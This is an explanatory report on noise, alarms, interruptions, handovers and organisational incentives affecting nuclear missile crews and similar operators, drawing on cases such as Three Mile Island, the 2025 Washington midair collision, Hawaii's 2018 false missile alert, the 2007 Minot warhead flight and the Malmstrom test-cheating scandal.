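Szalma and Hancock (2011), in *Noise Effects on Human Performance*, pooled 242 studies comparing people working in noise with people working in quiet or less noise. On average, noise lowered performance by 0.31 standard deviations, so a typical person in noise did worse than about 62% of the comparison group. Noise reduced accuracy more than speed (0.43 against 0.14), so a crew in a noisy room may keep up its pace but make more errors. Noise hardly affected visual perception. The largest loss, 0.53, was in tasks that involved speaking or writing to someone, though only 17 studies covered these.

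The kind of sound made a large difference:

| Sound | Studies | Loss of performance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent speech | 101 | 0.80 |
| Continuous speech | 16 | 0.32, possibly zero |
| Continuous sound without speech | 91 | 0.24 |
| Intermittent sound without speech | 39 | none detected |

A conversation across the room is therefore likely to do more harm than a humming fan. Irrelevant speech is especially bad for remembering items in order, which is what an officer does when she copies a string of characters from a message. The last row doesn't show that alarms are harmless, because the volunteers could ignore the bleeps, whereas a crew has to find out what each alarm means.

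Sounds lasting about a minute or less seemed to do more damage than longer ones, probably because they were mostly intermittent, while the longer ones were mostly continuous. Of the studies with short exposures, 65 used intermittent sound and four used continuous sound. For longer exposures the numbers were six and 46. Szalma and Hancock suggest that people adapt if they have time, but in their own figures duration made little difference within each kind of sound. "Longer" also meant anything over 1.1 minutes, so the result is little help in predicting the effect of a 24-hour alert.

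When each was compared with quiet, sounds below 75 decibels did more harm than louder ones, perhaps because many of the softer sounds were speech. A decibel limit designed to protect hearing will therefore not necessarily protect concentration.

Andrew Smith, another noise researcher, objected that the review had left out some areas of research and that its comparisons between conditions had conceptual problems. Szalma and Hancock (2012) responded in *What's All The Noise?*. They had deliberately left out one area, how people perform after noise disturbs their sleep, so their average excludes what may be the greatest harm to a missile crew. Later researchers pooled 65 experiments on reading and found that noise, speech and music each impaired it slightly but reliably. This supports the direction of the earlier result more than its size.

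Complete silence may not be ideal either. Szalma and Hancock cite an experiment in which noise improved performance on a short, dull monitoring task, apparently by keeping people engaged. It is unknown whether noise would still help after six hours.

### Capsules and submarines

Crews and visitors have described noise in the capsule, but their accounts give no decibel readings and no count of alarms or awakenings, so we can't tell from them whether an officer wakes twice a night or ten times. Any sleep study of missile crews should therefore measure noise with a sound meter.

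Submarine builders work hard to silence machinery so that an enemy can't hear the boat through the water. Quieter machinery may also help the crew sleep, but it doesn't reduce noise from announcements or crewmates coming off watch. Navies have good reason to keep acoustic measurements secret, so outsiders have little data.

### Alarm floods

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than operators can deal with them. The standard example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

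The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms among the hundred or more that sounded. The printer that listed alarms in order fell more than two hours behind. The operators took over two hours to shut off the leak, partly because the valve light was misleading and their training had taught them to worry about too much water in the system, not too little. The alarms added to the delay by making it harder to find the evidence they needed to correct their diagnosis.

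The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have numerical guidance on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, from a British engineering users' association, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable in normal running, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major fault, it rates fewer than 10 alarms as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. ISA-18.2, an American standard, gives about six alarms an hour as acceptable and 12 as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes and suggests that a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. These limits come mainly from industrial experience, so they are sensible targets but not measurements of the point at which operators fail.

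These alarm limits also assume that everyone within earshot is awake. One alarm every ten minutes would be a reasonable workload for the officer on watch, but her colleague would hear 36 alarms during six hours in bed. A capsule therefore needs a much lower limit, or alarms that reach only the officer on watch.

Counting alarms can also exaggerate the number of problems. When a distant earthquake set off faults on all ten of Major Johnston's missiles at Minot, he had ten alarms with one cause. He would have suspected a shared cause sooner if his display had grouped simultaneous faults.

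### When most alarms are false

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted volunteers' work with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten volunteers answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true. This is dangerous when people can't tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who answers a quarter of them at random will miss about three quarters of the true ones. People who have to approve many requests from an AI system may fall into a similar habit.

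Experienced staff do not always behave this way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alarms that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alarms left more alarms unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring the true ones or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alarm sounded.

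The difference probably arises because controllers can check a radar picture. Early-warning officers can also check an alarm against the sensors, as they did in 1979 and 1980. The cry-wolf effect should be worse for someone whose only evidence is the alarm.

### Interruptions and the Washington collision

People can lose their place in a task when they are interrupted. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had volunteers carry out steps in a fixed order and occasionally interrupted them. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of just over four seconds tripled it. Someone with two duties faces this problem constantly, because each duty interrupts the other.

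On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was handling both the airport's aeroplanes and the helicopters passing through. The tower's rules normally gave these jobs to two people until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but supervisors could combine them. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jobs had been combined since 3:40 p.m.

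The controller told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He thought about asking for a second controller but did not, because a helicopter then left the area. In the last two minutes his traffic rose to 12 aircraft, and he spent 72 of the 120 seconds on the radio. With separate controllers, one would have handled the seven aeroplanes and another the five helicopters.

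Two colleagues might have caught the conflict. An assistant was responsible for watching for dangerous situations, but in the combined job she also had to follow helicopters, and she was writing down their details just before the collision. The supervisor had been at his position for more than two hours, with no rule requiring him to take a break, and did not remember hearing an alarm. The NTSB concluded that lost sleep was unlikely to have been a factor, but that his long spell at the position had probably dulled his attention. It inferred this from research on similar work, since nobody had measured his alertness.

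The tower's conflict alarm sounded 26 seconds before the collision. Controllers heard it often, and the NTSB cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alarms are nuisance alarms. It also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. The controller still responded in about six seconds, part of which he spent finishing an exchange with another helicopter. The prescribed response was to warn both crews and tell them which way to turn, but he only asked the Army crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. The crew never received the instruction to pass behind because someone on the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked it.

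The NTSB lists the workload of the combined jobs among the causes, but it found that the tower had enough staff on duty to separate them. The underlying hazard existed whether or not the jobs were combined, because the helicopter route could bring helicopters within about 75 feet of the landing path even when pilots kept to the permitted altitude. The helicopter crew twice said that they had the jet in sight, and a second controller might have believed them too. Splitting the jobs would also not have let the two crews hear each other, since helicopters and aeroplanes used different radio frequencies.

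A controller with only five helicopters to follow would have had a better chance of noticing that one was getting too close. The NTSB says only that the crew "might" have received an earlier and more effective warning, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Some of the tower's controllers preferred to combine the jobs when traffic was light, because they then didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. That is a reasonable argument for combining them, but only if someone separates them again when traffic builds up.

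### Handing over the watch

At a handover, the person taking over needs to know the present situation, any unfinished work, what is out of service and what is likely to happen next. Both people must also know exactly when responsibility passes. Missing equipment is easy to overlook because the console may not draw attention to it. On the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, but the night shift didn't know. When another pump failed, they started the one without its valve, and 167 people died in the explosions and fire that followed.

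The reasons for a temporary arrangement can also get lost. The supervisor on duty during the Washington collision was not the one who had combined the two jobs. He regarded the arrangement as standard, and seven months earlier the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to record their reasons. The NTSB could not find out why his predecessor had combined the jobs. Without knowing the reason, he could not tell whether it still applied.

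A fixed handover format seems to help. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) taught doctors at nine children's hospitals to hand over patients in a set order and had the incoming doctor repeat the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Missile crews already have several good protections, including meeting face to face and having plenty of time, but the outgoing officers have to recall the details at the end of a 24-hour alert, when they are most tired.

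### The false missile warning in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the state agency took 13 minutes to tell the public on social media that there was no missile, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the warning system.

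The false alert came out of a drill. WABE's *Worker Who Sent Hawaii False Alert Thought Missile Attack Was Imminent* describes how the night supervisor called the day shift's warning officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command. The recording he played began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but also included the words "this is not a drill". The FCC considered the phrase an error in the script. Yoshioka's (2018) *False Missile Alert Investigation Released Miyagi Resigns* reports that Bruce Oliveira, the retired general who investigated for the state, said staff had practised the protocol 26 times. He may have been referring only to the repeated "exercise". If the earlier drills also included the contradictory phrase, it had done no harm until then.

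Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert Top Administrator Resigns* (2018) reports that officials could find only one other drill held at a shift change, a few hours earlier at the previous change. The night supervisor had told his replacement about the planned drill, but the two misunderstood each other. The Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the regulator's finding that the drill therefore went ahead without enough supervision.

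The FCC found that the employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert had meant to send a real warning. Journalists had at first blamed the screen, reporting that he picked the wrong item from a menu. The software asked him to confirm, but it used the same question for tests and real warnings. A clearer question might have stopped an accidental click, but it would have done little to stop someone who believed that a missile was coming. The state's report still listed poor software design among the causes, alongside weak management controls and human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

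It is harder to establish whether he believed it. Next TV's *FCC: Human Error, Lack of Safeguards Led to Hawaii's False Alarm* reported that the FCC's preliminary findings left open the possibility that he knew it was a drill when he sent the warning. The FCC's final report accepted that he thought the threat was real. He had heard the words "this is not a drill", but colleagues who heard the same recording understood that it was an exercise. When told to cancel the warning, he "just sat there and didn't respond", according to the state's investigation, quoted in DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, which could be a sign of shock as well as confusion.

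The agency let one person send a missile warning to the whole state. The most useful remedy is a rule requiring a second officer's agreement. It would probably have stopped this warning whatever the sender believed, because the others in the room knew it was a drill.

### Remedies, strongest first

Safety engineers generally prefer measures that don't rely on people behaving well every time. They first try to remove a hazard, then to contain it, and turn to procedures and training last. Nobody has tested this order in trials on missile crews, but the cases above fit it.

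The strongest step is to remove the source of the distraction. After the Washington collision, the Federal Aviation Administration took the dangerous stretch of helicopter route off its charts, which protects crews however busy the controller is. The equivalent in a control room is to delete alarms that require no action and repair equipment that keeps setting off false ones. Supervisors can also avoid running drills during a shift change.

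Engineers can contain the alarms and noises that have to stay. A solid partition would help a sleeping officer more than a curtain does, and a bed above ground would help more still. Alarms can go to a headset worn by the person on watch. The NTSB wants conflict alarms that show how serious the conflict is, so that controllers can tell urgent alarms from nuisance alarms. A warning agency can run its drills on a separate system that cannot reach the public.

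The next step is to add people or reduce their duties. The NTSB recommended limiting how long air traffic supervisors can stay at their position, and recording the reason whenever they combine another job with the local controller's. A second officer is a valuable check on a critical message, but is less reliable than a physical barrier because both people may misunderstand the same thing.

Procedures are cheaper but easier to forget or bypass. They include a fixed format for handovers and a ban on interrupting someone during a critical checklist. After the false warning, Hawaii's agency prepared a correction template and required more supervision of drills, according to Civil Beat. The template should help the agency correct a false warning sooner, though it will not prevent one.

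Training and personal equipment are the weakest measures when used alone. Earplugs help people sleep but may block an alarm they need to hear. Training can prepare people for problems that design has not removed, but they forget it without practice. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration taught controllers a method for spotting threats and errors before they cause an accident. The NTSB found no evidence that the agency had repeated the course, and none of the controllers involved in the 2025 collision recognised the method's name.

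## Change what the organisation rewards and punishes

The controller in the Washington collision thought about asking for a second controller and decided against it. People on watch often have to decide whether to ask for help, do a slow check in full or admit a mistake, and they know what has happened to colleagues who did these things. In two well-documented US Air Force cases, daily working life encouraged people to act differently from what the written rules required.

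### The flight from Minot, check by check

In August 2007 the Air Force was moving old cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, after taking out their nuclear warheads. B-52 bombers carried six missiles under each wing, on a rack called a pylon. On 30 August a bomber took off with six missiles that still had their warheads.

In *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Major General Douglas Raaberg, who interviewed more than 70 people, traced the error to the schedule. A maintenance supervisor had replaced one of the two planned pylons with another. Some parts of the substitute's missiles were closer to their expiry date, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Technicians prepared the substitute, but supervisors ran their meetings from slides that still listed the original. One supervisor copied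 the original's number onto a whiteboard, and on 29 August a team went to fetch that pylon.

Five people or teams should then have noticed the warheads:

| Who | What the procedure required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter team | Shine a torch into a small window on every missile and read the payload label, before doing anything else | Opened the shelter at 8:49 and had the pylon out by 9:12; a tow driver saw nobody with a torch |
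| Tow driver | Confirm the payload before hooking up the trailer | Hooked it up without confirming |
| Munitions controller | Look up the pylon's status in a database | Gave permission to move it without looking |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Accepted them without verifying |
| Bomber's radar navigator | Check every missile on both pylons | Checked one missile, on the harmless pylon |

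The chief of the maintenance bay did object. When a supervisor in the handling section called that morning, she told him that her staff had never prepared that pylon. He looked at a schedule, which didn't list it, and called the team at the shelter. The team's leader told him he had the wrong schedule and that the pylon was on the whiteboard. The supervisor checked the whiteboard and another schedule, was satisfied, and never called the chief back. The whiteboard repeated the error in the slides, so checking it could not confirm that the slides were right, but someone at the shelter could have settled the question by reading one label.

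According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours until a crew there did the required check and found the warheads. Raaberg concluded that the bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles but could have dropped them in an emergency.

### How the shortcuts became normal

Some of this was poor work by particular people. Raaberg found that one supervisor in the handling section routinely berated his staff, who felt they couldn't go to him for help. But the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the defense secretary, talked to other crews and found that more than one team took the shortcuts. To save time, crews had begun hooking up the trailer during the first check in the shelter, which should take about 45 minutes. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature and a check of serial numbers each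 time bomber weapons changed hands. Crews had once marked harmless pylons with several placards and a ring of orange cones, but at Minot they had come to use only a sheet of paper.

Some crew members did not think "verify" meant looking. The navigator said crews had learned to check only a sample, and leaders at Barksdale told Raaberg that this had become a habit in the squadron. The shortcuts saved time on every job and did no visible harm, because the missiles nearly always contained what people expected.

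Inspectors did not notice the problems at Minot, whose bomber wing had passed most of its 12 major inspections since 1996. The board found that some inspections of readiness for war had required the wing to prepare only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the board's inquiry, told the Senate that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

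A surprise test in June 2007 came closer to revealing the problem. Two handlers failed it on the procedures for opening a shelter and checking the missiles, and the sergeant on that team had the same role on 29 August. The test covered the step that later failed, but Raaberg dismissed the result as a "sliver" of a trend. Guards also logged when shelters opened and closed, so a manager could have compared the logs with the 45-minute standard to see whether crews were regularly finishing too soon.

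The Air Force relieved three commanders and disciplined other staff (Baker, 2007, *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*). Two of the three had taken command only that June. Raaberg's task included identifying people for possible punishment, and he lost some of his best witnesses when several of those closest to the error became suspects and used their right to silence. The discipline may still have been justified.

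### A pass mark of 90% and a target of 100%

Air Force leaders responded to the 2007 flight by insisting even harder on perfection. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, traces the policy of allowing nuclear crews no mistakes to at least that episode. Inspections became severe. In August 2013 Malmstrom's missile wing failed an entire inspection after making errors in one of several exercises, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *341st Missile Wing receives unsatisfactory rating in inspection*.

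Missile officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%. Air Force secretary Deborah Lee James acknowledged in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that commanders had sometimes chosen whom to promote based on the scores alone. Officers therefore felt they needed 100%.

The difference between the two standards is larger than it sounds. Suppose an officer has a 97% chance of getting any question right. She will pass a 30-question test about 99% of the time, since she can afford three errors. But her chance of a perfect score is

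$$0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$$

and her chance of three perfect scores in a month is about 6%. A well-prepared officer will fall short of perfection in nearly every month of her career unless she has help.

Officers at Malmstrom sent each other test answers by phone. Air Force investigators found the messages on phones they had seized from several officers while looking into drug use. The messages ran from November 2011 to November 2013, and one included a photograph of a classified answer. Four officers were at the centre of the exchange. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran Global Strike Command, said that none of those involved had needed the answers to pass.

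Wilson's investigators blamed the demand for perfection, and also found that commanders had sent mixed messages. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, leaders pressed young officers for high scores while quietly tolerating some bending of the rules. The inquiry concluded that no commander knew about the specific cheating at Malmstrom, yet 60% of the crew members who answered a survey there said that their squadron leaders knew officers were sharing tests. Both could be true if commanders knew that some help was common but not who was texting whom. The officers may also have been wrong about what their leaders knew. But an officer who believed that leaders already knew had little reason to think that reporting a colleague would do any good.

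James said that one person speaking up could have changed everything. The Air Force then removed nine of the base's leaders for failing to notice what their crews were doing, and the wing commander resigned. Reporters pointed out that Wilson had also criticised these leaders for supervising too closely. He replied that a commander can know what is going on without directing every action. The distinction is fair, but a commander is unlikely to learn about cheating when admitting it could end an officer's career.

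It is unclear whether officers cheated at the other two missile bases. Wilson said investigators had found no evidence of it, but they did not search phones there as they had at Malmstrom. He had asked every missile crew member in the force whether they knew anything that might disqualify someone from nuclear duty, and nobody outside Malmstrom reported cheating. An officer could have lost the job over a truthful "yes", so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that nobody cheated.

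### How many officers took part

Published figures for the cheating range from 34 to 100. Most of them are correct for the date or the category they describe:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 34 | Officers implicated in the first announcement, in January 2014 |
| 92 | Officers under investigation by the end of that month |
| 98 | Cases that criminal investigators had passed to Wilson's inquiry |
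| 88 | Cases that the inquiry reviewed |
| 79 | Cases that the inquiry substantiated (it cleared the other nine officers) |
| 100 | Officers implicated by 27 March, after further work |
| 91 | Those of the 100 whose cases were with commanders; criminal investigators kept nine |
| 82 | Officers facing discipline |

The first figure comes from *34 ICBM Launch Officers Implicated in Cheating Probe* (2014), the last from PBS, and the rest from the March briefing. The 82 appears to be the 91 minus the nine whom the inquiry had cleared. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis by an Air Force officer, gives both 98 and 89. The 98 matches the briefing, but the 89 matches none of its categories.

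The most useful figure is 79, because investigators had finished and upheld those cases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) reports that the base had roughly 190 launch officers, so about two in five had taken part or kept quiet. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 of the 79 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the cheating and said nothing.

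### Burnout, open doors and sleeping crews

Two months before the scandal broke, the Associated Press obtained an unpublished study of the missile force by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout?* (2013), RAND's researchers confidentially interviewed about 100 people, including 13 launch officers and 20 junior guards. Participants rated their experience of work from one to seven, and the researchers treated an average of four or more as burnout. Launch officers and guards both averaged 4.4.

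Thirteen people are too few to establish much about the officers. If their scores typically differed from the average by one point, the margin of error would be about 0.6, so the true average could have been anywhere from 3.8 to 5.0. The study also found that the court-martial rate in the missile force was 129% higher than in the whole Air Force in 2011, and 145% higher in 2012. Those rates cover guards and maintenance staff as well as launch officers.

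The Air Force replied that two of its own surveys, of more than 3,500 and more than 7,000 people, showed morale close to the service's average. These staff were also answering their employer, and a large sample doesn't remove any bias that causes. The Air Force answered the court-martial figures with a different measure, minor punishments, which were below the service's average in the missile force in 2013.

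The missile force's leaders were not always frank themselves. Its commander, Major General Michael Carey, told the Associated Press in 2013 that morale at Minot was "not bad". A month later, according to the Air Force's inspector general, he told colleagues on a trip to Moscow that his group had the worst morale.

The Air Force punished four officers in 2013 over open blast doors, but former missileers told the Center for Public Integrity that crews had long left the doors open while someone slept. Obeying the rule deprived a colleague of sleep, and breaking it rarely had consequences. A commander at Minot emailed his crews that April, telling them to "crush any rules violators" and to stop leaving the doors open, and 17 officers came off alert duty for two months. But crews still had the same reason to leave the doors open. A lock that the officer who was awake could operate safely alone,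 or a bed upstairs, might have removed that reason.

Falling asleep is different because it is not usually a choice. The three crew members who fell asleep at Minot in July 2008 had launch codes with them, though the Air Force said the codes were already out of date. Punishing people for falling asleep may encourage them to arrange a nap in advance, but it also discourages them from telling anyone that they are too tired to go on.

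### Why a sensible officer stays silent

Suppose an officer makes a harmless mistake that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it will set her career back by R months, through retraining and a weaker appraisal. If she hides it, there is a chance d that someone will find out, and the concealment will then set her back by P months. If she cares only about her career, she will report the mistake when

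$$R < d \times P$$

The next table starts with invented values of 12 months for reporting, 36 months for a discovered concealment and a 5% chance of discovery.

| Change | Cost of reporting (months) | Expected cost of hiding (months) | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1.8 | Hide |
| Double the punishment for hiding | 12 | 3.6 | Hide |
| Double the punishment and the chance of discovery | 12 | 7.2 | Hide |
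| Raise the chance of discovery to 40% | 12 | 14.4 | Report |
| Cut the cost of reporting to one month | 1 | 1.8 | Report |

Harsher punishment does little to stop people hiding errors when they are unlikely to be caught. Better detection works only if supervisors can find a large share of hidden errors, which takes a lot of effort and is impossible for some errors. The easiest change is to make reporting an error nearly harmless to the person who reports it.

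Tiredness is harder to deal with because it leaves no trace. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected penalty for hiding it falls to 0.36 months, or about 11 days. An officer will then admit to being unfit for duty only if she expects to lose less than that by doing so, which probably means letting her swap an alert without an entry in her record. She also knows that a colleague will have to take her place, so a lack of spare crews discourages honesty even when commanders are kind.

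Punishing silence can also discourage people who would like to speak up. An officer who learns of cheating and says nothing for a month can no longer report it without admitting to a month of silence. At Malmstrom, this applied to the five who knew of the cheating but did not take part. A short amnesty for late reports would let such people come forward without being punished for the delay.

Many real officers would report a mistake out of duty, whatever the calculation. But the calculation still matters for the rest, and an organisation that relies on conscience to get mistakes reported puts its most honest people at a disadvantage.

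The main objection is that people may become careless if errors have few consequences for them. This objection is weak for slips, which nobody chooses to make, but stronger for deliberate shortcuts such as skipping the payload check. Safety specialists therefore usually advise protecting people who report honest errors and punishing deliberate violations and concealment. Habits shared by a whole unit are the difficult cases, because people may think they are following the correct procedure. The Barksdale navigator, for example, believed that checking a sample was the proper method.

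The Air Force has sometimes treated honest error this way. In May 2014 a maintenance team chief at F.E. Warren took a step not in his instructions and did about $1.8 million of damage to a missile. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Strike Command completes accident investigation*, he and his two colleagues lost their certification, retrained and went back to work. But the Associated Press reported in 2016 that the Air Force had not disclosed the accident to a Pentagon team that was reviewing the nuclear forces at the time. A base or a whole service can face the same calculation as the officer in the example.

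### The Personnel Reliability Program

The Personnel Reliability Program screens everyone who works with American nuclear weapons before they start and monitors them afterwards. Staff must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's, including illness, medication, drinking and money trouble. Commanders can suspend someone or withdraw the certification the job requires. The Center for Public Integrity says people who have had drug or alcohol problems can sometimes return after treatment.

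The program is meant to keep severely depressed or drunk officers from being in charge of ten missiles. Its weakness is that it relies heavily on people disclosing problems that may get them removed from their posts. In the terms of the worked example, it increases R for the people whose honesty matters most.

Removal rates can't show how serious this is. In the early 1990s, nearly 4% of the nuclear workforce, around 2,600 people, lost their certification each year. In 2007 the figure was 1.83%, or about 310 people from a workforce perhaps a quarter of the size. The rate may have fallen because staff became healthier, commanders became more lenient, or people learned to say less.

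Pilots are the nearest comparison, because they too can lose their work by admitting they are ill. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots, and 56% said they had avoided or distorted medical care for fear of losing their medical certificate. Pilots with something to hide may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. Nobody has published a similar survey of this program, but in 2026 Ramie found a "culture of silence" among missileers, which is consistent with the pilot survey.

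A commander could reduce the risk by ensuring that asking for help doesn't automatically lead to removal. For example, a doctor might be allowed to take an officer off alert for two weeks without telling the squadron why, and report to the commander only if the problem persisted or was dangerous. Some officers would misuse this, but others would get treatment early. The commander would lose little, because officers who hide their problems are already on duty.

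### How aviation collects confessions

American aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme since the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew who crashed.

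The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its staff read each report, may telephone the author for details, and then remove the names before releasing anything. If the FAA finds out about a violation by another route, it will still waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years.

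This rewards reporting as well as making it less risky. A pilot who has made an honest mistake is better off reporting it, because the report protects her if someone else noticed the mistake. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

The scheme's reports can't show how often errors happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Aviation has also become safer for many other reasons, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the scheme.

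Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in a missile force. A base has only about 190 launch officers, so a description of an unusual fault on a certain night would identify the crew. An enemy who obtained the reports would also learn where the force is weak. An outside body with security clearances could read the reports in full and send bases only general lessons, though this would leave out some useful detail.

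Attitudes may be as much of an obstacle as secrecy. *Fatigue in a Bravery Culture* (Romero, 2016) compared police and homeland-security command centres with air traffic control and nuclear power. Romero, then a Los Angeles police captain, found that the two civilian industries continually collected data on human error, while the command centres did not. He attributed this partly to a "bravery culture" brought in from police work. The command centres also had not yet had a serious accident caused by fatigue, and such accidents had forced change in the other two fields. Missile crews are somewhere in between, since they have strict procedures like a power station's and a military distaste for admitting weakness.

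### Four theories, tested on two cases

Sociologists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He warned that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity.

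The June 1980 false alarm fits Perrow's theory well, because a message that NORAD sent to test its lines combined with a failing chip to produce false warnings of an attack. The Minot flight doesn't fit, because its steps followed one another over more than a day and anyone could have stopped the process by looking through a window.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which had few serious accidents for such dangerous work. Their explanation, which became known as high-reliability theory, credited overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and junior staff who had the authority to act. The missile force had the checks and the training, but its junior officers lacked the authority. Wilson complained that a decision a lieutenant or captain should have been able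 to make had to wait for a call to the squadron or group commander. The theory does fit the Barksdale crew who found the warheads, because they did the full check even though everyone believed the missiles were harmless.

Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found more near-accidents than outsiders had known about and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. He also stressed that organisations fail to learn because they protect their reputations and blame operators. Wilson told reporters that there would probably have been no scandal at Malmstrom without the four officers at its centre, although his own investigators had found a problem with the culture of the whole force. Sagan later argued that additional checks can backfire if each person relies on the others. Raaberg's account of Minot supports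 this, since he found that everyone assumed the others were doing their jobs.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers saw damage to the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets on flights before Challenger broke up in 1986, and each time judged it acceptable. As flights kept succeeding, more damage came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it describes the shrinking payload checks, the open blast doors and the shared test answers better than any of the other theories. The shuttle engineers mostly followed their organisation's rules and recorded their reasoning, so a reviewer could have read about the problem, but the crews at Minot broke written rules without recording it, so an inspector would have had to watch them work to catch the problem.

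These are weak tests, because both cases are famous for having gone wrong. Shortcuts that become normal and never cause trouble don't lead to investigations. The high-reliability theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can say that any organisation that fails was never highly reliable. A fairer test would rate several bases in advance on how freely staff report errors, then compare how many serious incidents each base has.

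Fujii-Takamoto objects that the Air Force chose too narrow a theory for its inquiry into the cheating. Its investigators used the psychologist James Reason's model, in which safeguards are like slices of Swiss cheese and accidents happen when the holes line up. Fujii-Takamoto argues that this left out nearly 25 years of neglect after the Cold War, when the Air Force passed the missiles from one command to another. That history helps explain why missile officers felt they had poor career prospects. But all three bases shared that history, so it can't by itself explain why investigators found cheating only at Malmstrom, unless cheating at the other two went undetected.

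### What changed after 2014

Global Strike Command's improvement programme drew on nearly 2,000 surveys and interviews with 835 people, and produced nearly 400 proposed actions. The most important change was to the monthly tests. Officers still needed 90% to pass, but commanders would record only whether they passed. This removes the motive to cheat for an officer who knows 97% of the answers, but not for one who knows 88% and would fail about half the time.

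Wilson also planned to assess crews as the Air Force assesses pilots, on a 17-month cycle of written tests, a simulator session and observation during real duty. Observation comes closest to what the Minot case called for, provided inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced. According to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*, the board had already advised cutting the number of inspections about three and a half years after the Minot flight, well before the cheating came to light.

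Other reforms gave junior officers more authority and better prospects. Crew commanders were to make more decisions without calling a superior, and local commanders gained more control over the Personnel Reliability Program. The Air Force found $19 million that year for work such as refurbishing launch control centres, and later in 2014 it began paying some missile staff extra each month. Better pay and buildings may help to keep people in the job, but they do little to change what happens to an officer who reports an error.

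The defense secretary also ordered two wider reviews of the nuclear forces. Welch, who had led the inquiry into the Minot flight, co-led the external review (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015). The reforms have lasted in some respects. In the thesis *Missileer*, Chapman (2017), a missile officer, welcomed the separate career path for missileers and the promotion of Global Strike Command to a four-star command, but warned against treating them as a cure for the Air Force's long neglect of its missile crews.

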